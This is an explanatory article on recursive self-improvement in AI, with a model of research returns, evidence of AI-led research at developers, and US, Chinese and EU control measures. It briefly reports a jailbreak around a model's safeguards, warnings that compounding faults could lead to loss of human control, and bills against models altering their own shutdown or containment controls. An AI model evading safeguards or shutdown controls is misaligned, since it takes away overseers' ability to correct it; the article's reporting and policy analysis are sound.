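# State control of self-improving and general-purpose AI, and cooperation on dangerous designs

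## What are general-purpose AI and recursive self-improvement?

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of tasks, including ones nobody specifically built it for. For example, a model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude can translate a letter, repair a program or plan an experiment. The developers of the most capable models are known as frontier developers. They are currently a handful of companies, though a state body could be one too. These developers now use AI for a growing part of the work of building the next AI. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) would occur if AI systems designed and built better AI systems, which then did the same. That prospect has led some people to propose that governments control how the technology develops, and that states and companies warn one another about ways of building AI that are likely to produce something dangerous.

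Progress in AI comes mainly from more compute and from algorithmic progress. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Between 2012 and 2017, for instance, the compute needed to run image-recognition software at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18, according to OpenAI figures in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). More compute requires factories, chips and power stations, while better methods mostly require research, which AI might do itself.

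### Good's argument and the stages in between

The British mathematician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought someone would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

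Good's argument has a gap apart from the mistaken date. A machine that can improve its own design will not necessarily do so faster and faster, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Good also wrote as though humans would do all the design work until the machine arrived and none afterward. In practice, AI has taken over the work piece by piece, and it helps to distinguish three stages.

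In the first stage, AI is a tool. A researcher asks a chatbot for a few lines of code and copies them into a file. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 description by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, of its own working habits, places this stage between 2023 and 2025.

When AI leads part of the research, a person supplies a goal and the AI works out the method, writes and runs the code, and reports back. It may hand parts of the work to other AI agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps instead of only answering questions. People still decide what is worth doing and whether to believe the result.

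In full recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI chooses the problems, runs the experiments and trains its successor without any human contribution. Nobody has reached this point. Anthropic wrote that it is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

### A model of the feedback loop

Whether the self-improvement loop speeds up or slows down depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI provides more and better research labour, but the easy discoveries are made first, so later ones are harder. A simple mathematical model combines both effects into one number.

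Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking a fixed stock of chips can deliver. Let I be all the research effort that anyone has ever put into improving that software. Suppose that

A = I^r

where r measures the returns to research. Each time cumulative effort doubles, software doubles r times. If r is 2, a doubling of effort brings two doublings of software; if r is 0.5, it brings half of one.

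If AI does the research, the effort added each month is proportional to A, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double A, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the workforce is also twice as large, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

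Each doubling is faster than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. Forethought estimated that software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes about 5.3 months with r = 1.2 (a factor of 0.89) and about 8.1 months with r = 0.7 (a factor of 1.35).

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
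| 2nd | 5.3 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 3rd | 4.8 | 6 | 10.9 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 6 | 14.6 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 6 | 19.7 |
| First ten together | about 38 months | 60 months | about 27 years |

In the r = 1.2 column, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so the times have a finite sum of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 55 months using the unrounded ratio. Taken literally, this means infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years. Physical limits would prevent this, but no one knows how far above today's systems those limits lie.

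Even if r is below 1, software could improve a great deal before progress slows much, provided it starts fast enough. The chips that train a frontier model can afterwards run many copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands in 2025 by Forethought's estimate, which expected millions within a few years. If the work of these copies cut the software's first doubling to one month, then even with r = 0.7 it would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before the slowdown became pronounced.

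Nobody can observe r directly. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing how fast a field's software became more efficient in the past with the growth in the number of researchers. Forethought collected such estimates from the research group Epoch AI. For computer vision the middle estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it was 0.8, for linear programming 1.1, for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) 1.6, and for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle 3.5. Most of these lie above 1, though the fields closest to today's language models are not the ones with the best data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent measurements of software progress over time are rare. A later essay, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives estimates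 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models whose ranges fall on both sides of 1, and calls the underlying measures of research input and output very imperfect. Counting researchers, for example, gives a newcomer the same weight as a leading scientist. r may well exceed 1, but the estimates are too uncertain for policy to rely on a precise value.

The formula also leaves out several factors. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Training a new model can take months, however clever its designers are. Many researchers working at once duplicate one another's work, and r may change as a field matures. Forethought treated limited compute and training time as the main obstacles, but thought there were plausible ways around them, since better algorithms also reduce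 the compute needed for experiments and training runs. Other omissions make the formula underestimate progress. For example, it holds the number of chips fixed, although developers keep buying more.

### How far the loop has gone

Most of the public evidence comes from the developers. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company first released its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat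 lower, because developers have tended to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Tests of research ability are more informative than line counts. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. The best model achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another trial, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

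There is less evidence that AI models can choose well what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour and asked Claude to suggest a better next step, without showing it the outcome. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher chose badly. Where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

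In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers report the share of their research that AI performs. It reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded the AI's part on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and leadership to full autonomy. Over 90% of the work reached at least the level of collaboration, and none reached full autonomy.

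The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but it is based on Claude's assessment of its own work. A task can also count as AI-led even if a person made the most important decision, which was to attempt it.

OpenAI's account is broadly similar. The company announced in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up or stop. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured where agents' performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run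 checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help and 79% of the checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's summary was that "humans are still central to AI development".

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

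The estimate rests on an index that combines the results of many capability tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a rate of roughly two years of earlier progress per year. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure dropped to 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

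Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was also cautious in its public wording, saying in a document published in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

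### Is it recursive self-improvement yet?

Some forecasters took METR's finding as a sign that the full loop is close. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all moved their forecasts earlier. They now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development, AI systems will be so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than those systems. In August, the most bullish of the group had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

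However, a doubling of speed could be a single step up, after which progress continues at the new rate until something else limits it, rather than a loop that feeds itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined which parts of the loop the new evidence supports. More capable models do seem to supply much more research labour than Davidson had expected. Whether extra labour keeps producing extra progress is less clear, because experiments need compute. Anthropic's speed-up is evidence against the extreme view that labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but it does not test the milder view that compute will cap the acceleration at several times today's pace. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson concluded that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way", despite working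 at Forethought, which has argued prominently that one is possible.

A simpler reason for doubt is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a process that has not sped up limits the whole. If people must still do a tenth of the work at the old speed, even infinitely fast AI on the rest makes the whole at most ten times faster. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, raised a related worry that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work, which would include choosing research directions.

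Anthropic replies that great insights are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude's judgement never improves, it argues, each human researcher can direct far more work than before. This is a good reason to expect continued acceleration, but a weaker reason to expect full RSI, because humans would still direct the work. On the evidence to the end of 2026, the leading developers are well into the stage where AI leads part of the research, and they are moving quickly, but humans still do the last and hardest part to automate. Outsiders may find it difficult to tell how long that will remain true. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

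### Why governments care

The first problem for governments is speed. In the r = 1.2 example above, if a government took two years to pass a law, AI software would become about 32 times as effective in the meantime. Rules based on counting chips or training compute, as many proposals are, would also become weaker, because the same hardware would deliver far more capability each year.

Good's proviso was that the machine be docile, and today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic warns that such faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control of the systems. Human review is one safeguard, but by Amdahl's law it increasingly limits the pace of development as other steps speed up, so it is the step a developer in a hurry has most reason to cut.

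The last concern is that a developer's early lead over its rivals could grow. Suppose two developers follow the r = 1.2 path and one starts six months earlier. When the leader completes its first doubling, its software is twice as good as the follower's. By its tenth doubling, it is about six times as good, although the gap in time has not changed. With r = 0.7, the lead instead shrinks to about 4%. A real follower could copy or steal the leader's methods, or buy more chips, so a real lead would be less safe than in this example. But a government that thinks r might be above 1 has reason to fear coming second and to distrust any rival that promises to wait. Anthropic favours having the option of a slowdown, but wants one only if each developer can verify that the others have slowed too.

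## How can a state control AI development, and how much do states control now?

State control means any legal or practical power that lets a government decide who may develop advanced AI, how they may do it, or whether anyone may do it. Forms of control differ in what they let the government stop, what they let officials see, and what legal power they require.

Many controls apply when a company releases a model to customers. Recursive self-improvement would happen earlier, inside the company, where a model can help build its successor before any customer uses it. A government could therefore have complete control over releases but very little over self-improvement.

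### Ten forms of control

The weakest form of control is a duty to report, which might require a developer to tell officials about its training runs, safety tests or accidents. This power does not let the government stop anything, and the government learns only what the developer discloses. An ordinary law can create such a duty. In 2023 President Biden imposed one under an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. His order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large compute clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) recounts. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

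Auditors can check a company's reports by reading internal records and interviewing staff, although the company may limit what they can publish, as Anthropic did with METR. An audit can't stop a company by itself, but a law can impose fines for failing one. Companies can also hire auditors voluntarily.

Government staff can test a model themselves if they have access before its release. They can find out, for example, whether it helps people break into computers. Such tests reveal little about how the company built the model, and they don't cover models that the company keeps for its own use. Early access gives officials time to object or use another power, but they can block the release only if a law allows it. The state needs a statute to compel access, unless the developer agrees to provide it.

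A government can require developers to get a licence before they release a model, which lets it stop a launch, or before they train one, which lets it stop the model from being made. It can demand information as a condition of either licence. In the United States, licensing would require a new law or an existing one that plausibly covers AI, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, expected courts to block any permit scheme that lacked one. Licensing may also conflict with free-speech law. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, and it is unclear whether they count as speech, according to Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. If they do, a licence to publish them could be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. Vagle recommends building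 free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. US agencies also usually have to consult the public before they make a rule, and the models they had in mind may be obsolete by the time they finish.

Export controls restrict what foreigners can get, such as chips, model weights or access to a model, but do not directly prevent development at home. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the controls can affect a company's foreign employees. Officials learn from these controls mainly what companies write in licence applications. A president can impose the controls quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already provides the legal power. The controls are much weaker against models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. Khawam (2026) argues in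 *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. Supreme Court decisions have also left only a narrow path for other federal rules on such models, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

A government can also compel production. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others, which in AI could mean deciding who gets scarce chips or computing time first. These orders stop private work only by taking up the capacity it needs, and officials see what they need to manage the orders. It is legally uncertain whether the Act could force a developer to build a model against its will.

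A government's power as a shareholder depends on the rights attached to its shares. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without a seat on the board, so it has little say in what Intel does. In US Steel it holds a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could include a veto over training runs. Buying shares normally requires a willing company and money that Congress has approved. In early June 2026 Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed public shareholding.

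Full ownership, or nationalization, lets the state decide everything a company does and examine anything it holds. Researchers can still resign, so the state might lose the people who know how to use the company's computers. A US president cannot nationalize a company alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Congress would have to pass a law, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners compensation, which would be enormous for the leading AI companies.

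In a national project, one government runs or directs a single AI development programme. It could own the companies involved or hire them. Officials could watch the research as it happened, including any self-improvement, and set its pace. But the project would not stop developers outside it unless the government also absorbed them, shut them down or cut off their chips. A US project would need funding from Congress.

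A ban stops all the AI development it covers, provided that people obey. It doesn't itself give officials any information, so it depends on inspections and on a definition that inspectors can apply. A domestic ban requires a statute, and extending it to foreign developers requires an agreement with other countries.

The order of this list is approximate. A small shareholding gives a government less power than a licence does, and a government may learn less from a ban without inspectors than from an audit.

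### Nationalization or something softer?

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of national AI project under way by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thought the government would eventually realize that no start-up could handle superintelligence or protect it from foreign spies. The government might then contract with the AI companies, much as it does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, rather than seize them.

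That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence. The programme would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and give AI priority for supplies.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research organization Convergence Analysis, thought the government was unlikely to take over AI companies. They pointed out that AI, unlike nuclear research in the 1940s, had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people working on it. Some of the leading laboratories were also tightly integrated into companies such as Google and Meta, so the government could not easily separate them. Cheng and Katzke instead predicted "soft nationalization", in which the companies stay private while the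 government takes control of the decisions it cares about, one power at a time, as its worries about national security grow. They listed thirteen groups of such powers, including closer oversight, limits on research, restrictions on customers and staff, and the purchase of shares.

A sufficiently frightened government might overcome these obstacles. Officials who believed that a company was about to build something more powerful than the state would worry less than usual about lawsuits and falling share prices. Cheng and Katzke thought that even then the government might not need to own anything, because it could get the kinds of control it wanted in other ways.

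Soft nationalization has so far been the better forecast. Congress has not created the project that the commission recommended. The closest thing is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, but it applies AI to scientific research rather than trying to build superintelligence. The government has, however, intervened in private developers' decisions several times. The Cairo Review also concludes that soft nationalization is under way, and expects it to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. It describes a path that starts with visibility, where officials know what companies are doing, then moves to conditional permission, and then to operational integration, where companies run secret projects for the government and give it priority. Nationalization would become a serious option only if all these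 failed or a crisis struck.

The comparison is a little unfair to Aschenbrenner, whose predicted dates have not arrived. Soft nationalization was also an easier forecast to get right, since thirteen groups of powers cover most things a government might do. Some events that could push Washington toward more control are quite plausible. The Cairo Review mentions a Chinese breakthrough, military dependence on frontier models, and a major training run that officials discover too late.

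### The US order of June 2026 and the withdrawal of two models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created a voluntary testing scheme. Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

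Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the scheme authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. The scheme also covers only one danger, hacking, so a model that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking would fall outside it. The two abilities probably overlap, though, since both involve a lot of programming.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a different power, export controls. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company had to switch the models off for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the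 safeguards on Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them too. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the 2018 export control law as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends these letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. But this directive was unprecedented in its breadth, because it cut off all foreigners, wherever they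 were, from models that had previously been free of export controls.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the requirement after 18 days in a letter dated June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced.

By then OpenAI had also accepted limits. On June 26 it confirmed it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

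Commentators who usually disagree about regulation agreed that the supposedly voluntary scheme was not voluntary in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that it had become involuntary licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called it "voluntary" in name only and noted that the administration had reportedly finished the detailed rules in early August but declined to publish them. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the general approach a "shadow AI policy". The rules were still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders did not know which models they covered or whether a developer could also share a model with foreign governments.

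"Licensing" fairly describes the system's effect, but the system lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable for companies, such as a published standard and a way to appeal. It also controls releases much more than research. The June directive, as Anthropic described it, did not forbid the company's American staff to use Mythos 5 internally, even to help build the next model. Foreign researchers' loss of access would have slowed that work but not stopped it.

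### The White House Accord and the state laws

On September 29, 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows Trump's preferred term for AI in general, which Trump told federal agencies to adopt the same day. It does not mean that the agreement is specifically about AI far beyond human ability. Trump signed alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks each company that trains or deploys frontier models for four layers of control:

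- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any hacking it was not meant to do
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

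The first layer covers training as well as release, so it comes closer to the research itself than the June order does. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord carries no penalties and creates no legal duty to show the reports to the government. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws.

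Binding US rules on AI safety have come mainly from individual US states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so SB 53 is one of the few laws that cover models before release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds mandatory annual audits from 2028. All three laws give officials information, but none requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

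### Proposals for stronger control

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main developers, disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would be based on the three state laws and override state rules on the same risks. Developers would have to submit the most capable models for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, before releasing them. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Anthropic's June statement supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, as long as a law set out a clear and fair process based on technical facts.

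OpenAI's blueprint would give the government more information, including about some research that never leads to a release. OpenAI asks CAISI, the federal testing body, to develop ways of measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement as an urgent priority, and to certify outside assessors who would periodically check developers' measurements. OpenAI argues that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, but under its proposal CAISI could only monitor that pace, not change it.

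Some members of Congress want roughly the same visibility, and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track AI self-improvement. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would go further. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would need the technical means to obey. They would also have to report incidents and, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, preserve records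 for later investigation. Unlike under a licensing system, developers could act without permission until the government objected. Lieu, who has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted the bill passed before the new Congress began, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license both the training and the deployment of models, regulate advanced chips, and receive reports from independent auditors inside every frontier company (Stan 2026, *'Civilizational extinction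 risk'*). Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches could face criminal penalties, as could anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. Deploying an AI model that destroyed civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. The bill would also ask the administration to seek enforceable agreements and use targeted export controls to deter China and other rivals from building dangerous AI.

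The reach of Khanna's proposed ban depends largely on what "recursively improve themselves" means. A broad definition could outlaw much of the research that Claude already leads at Anthropic, while a narrow one might cover only full recursive self-improvement, which nobody has reached. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary. At the end of September, the proposal was still a plan that Khanna had summarized for reporters.

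Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further still. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced on September 3, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until Congress sets safety rules, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The bill would also create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI.

None of these federal proposals has become law. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills as still in committee, with a new Congress due in January. Bills not passed by then expire, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

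California may move sooner. On December 7 a state senator introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The same day, Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported on a bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker to cap the share of compute that the largest laboratories may use for recursive self-improvement. It would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which would file monthly safety reports for independent checking. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. The caps would limit the research itself, even if no new model were released.

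### China

China's government probably has the power to take over its AI companies overnight, but the Cairo Review argues that it has less need to do so than people think because it can already influence them in many other ways. It can review their products, allocate compute, arrange partnerships with state-owned firms and have officials give "guidance" that companies would be unwise to ignore. The article calls this "state steering".

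China's main written rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers public chatbots. Article 19 allows officials to inspect services, and companies must then explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and bars them from collecting data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political content.

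Officially, much of this is registration, but the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that it has become licensing because the government can veto both the AI products citizens use and what those products say. That reading is reasonable, though the institute was warning against similar controls in the United States, so it had a reason to stress the resemblance to licensing.

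The Interim Measures have a large gap for self-improving AI. Article 2 exempts organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore use an unregistered model to help design its successor. China's 2023 ethics review rules do apply to research. They require an extra review by outside experts for some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems in settings that pose risks to safety or health, but they do not single out self-improvement. A government-backed safety framework of September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks of AI, but it is not binding.

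The Chinese government's informal power over companies probably matters more than these rules, but it is difficult to measure from outside because officials could tell a company to stop a project without publishing anything. Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but it cannot force researchers to make breakthroughs. The best Chinese developers depend on talented researchers, open exchange and room to experiment, as the Cairo Review points out, and a nationalized laboratory that lost these could fall behind even with plenty of state compute. A 2025 law reaffirmed the importance of private companies to the economy.

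### The European Union

The European Union has broader binding rules for frontier models than the US federal government. Its AI Act, which took effect in 2024, requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models (CGTN, 2026). The law presumes that a general-purpose model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach this threshold, which can be before training ends. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

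The European Commission's power over foreign AI developers depends on their wish to sell in Europe. It could keep an American model out of the European market, but the company could still use that model at home to build the next one. The EU AI Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it would not apply to a purely military AI project.

### Where current measures fall on the scale

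The table lists measures roughly from the weakest form of control to the strongest. Measures that combine several forms are ranked by the strongest one. No government in the table has used compelled production, full ownership or a national project to direct frontier AI development.

| Measure | Form of control | What the government can stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Reporting | Nothing | Revoked in January 2025 |
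| California's SB 53 | Reporting | Nothing directly; fines for violations | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reporting | Nothing directly; fines for violations | Begins January 2027 |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Government monitoring | Nothing | Bill in Congress |
| White House Accord | Voluntary audits | Nothing | Signed; no legal force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Reporting and audits | No advance veto | Begins 2027; audits from 2028 |
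| Trump's June 2026 order | Voluntary access before release | Nothing on paper | In force; detailed rules unpublished as of mid-October |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | Audits and compulsory testing | Nothing; CAISI only recommends | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | Reporting, testing and power to recall | Sale or use of a model in the EU | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders | Operation of models it considers too dangerous | Bill in Congress |
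| China's Interim Measures | Registration that works like licensing | Public AI services in mainland China | In force |
| June 12 directive to Anthropic | Export control | Access by foreigners; in effect, all customers | Lifted on June 30 |
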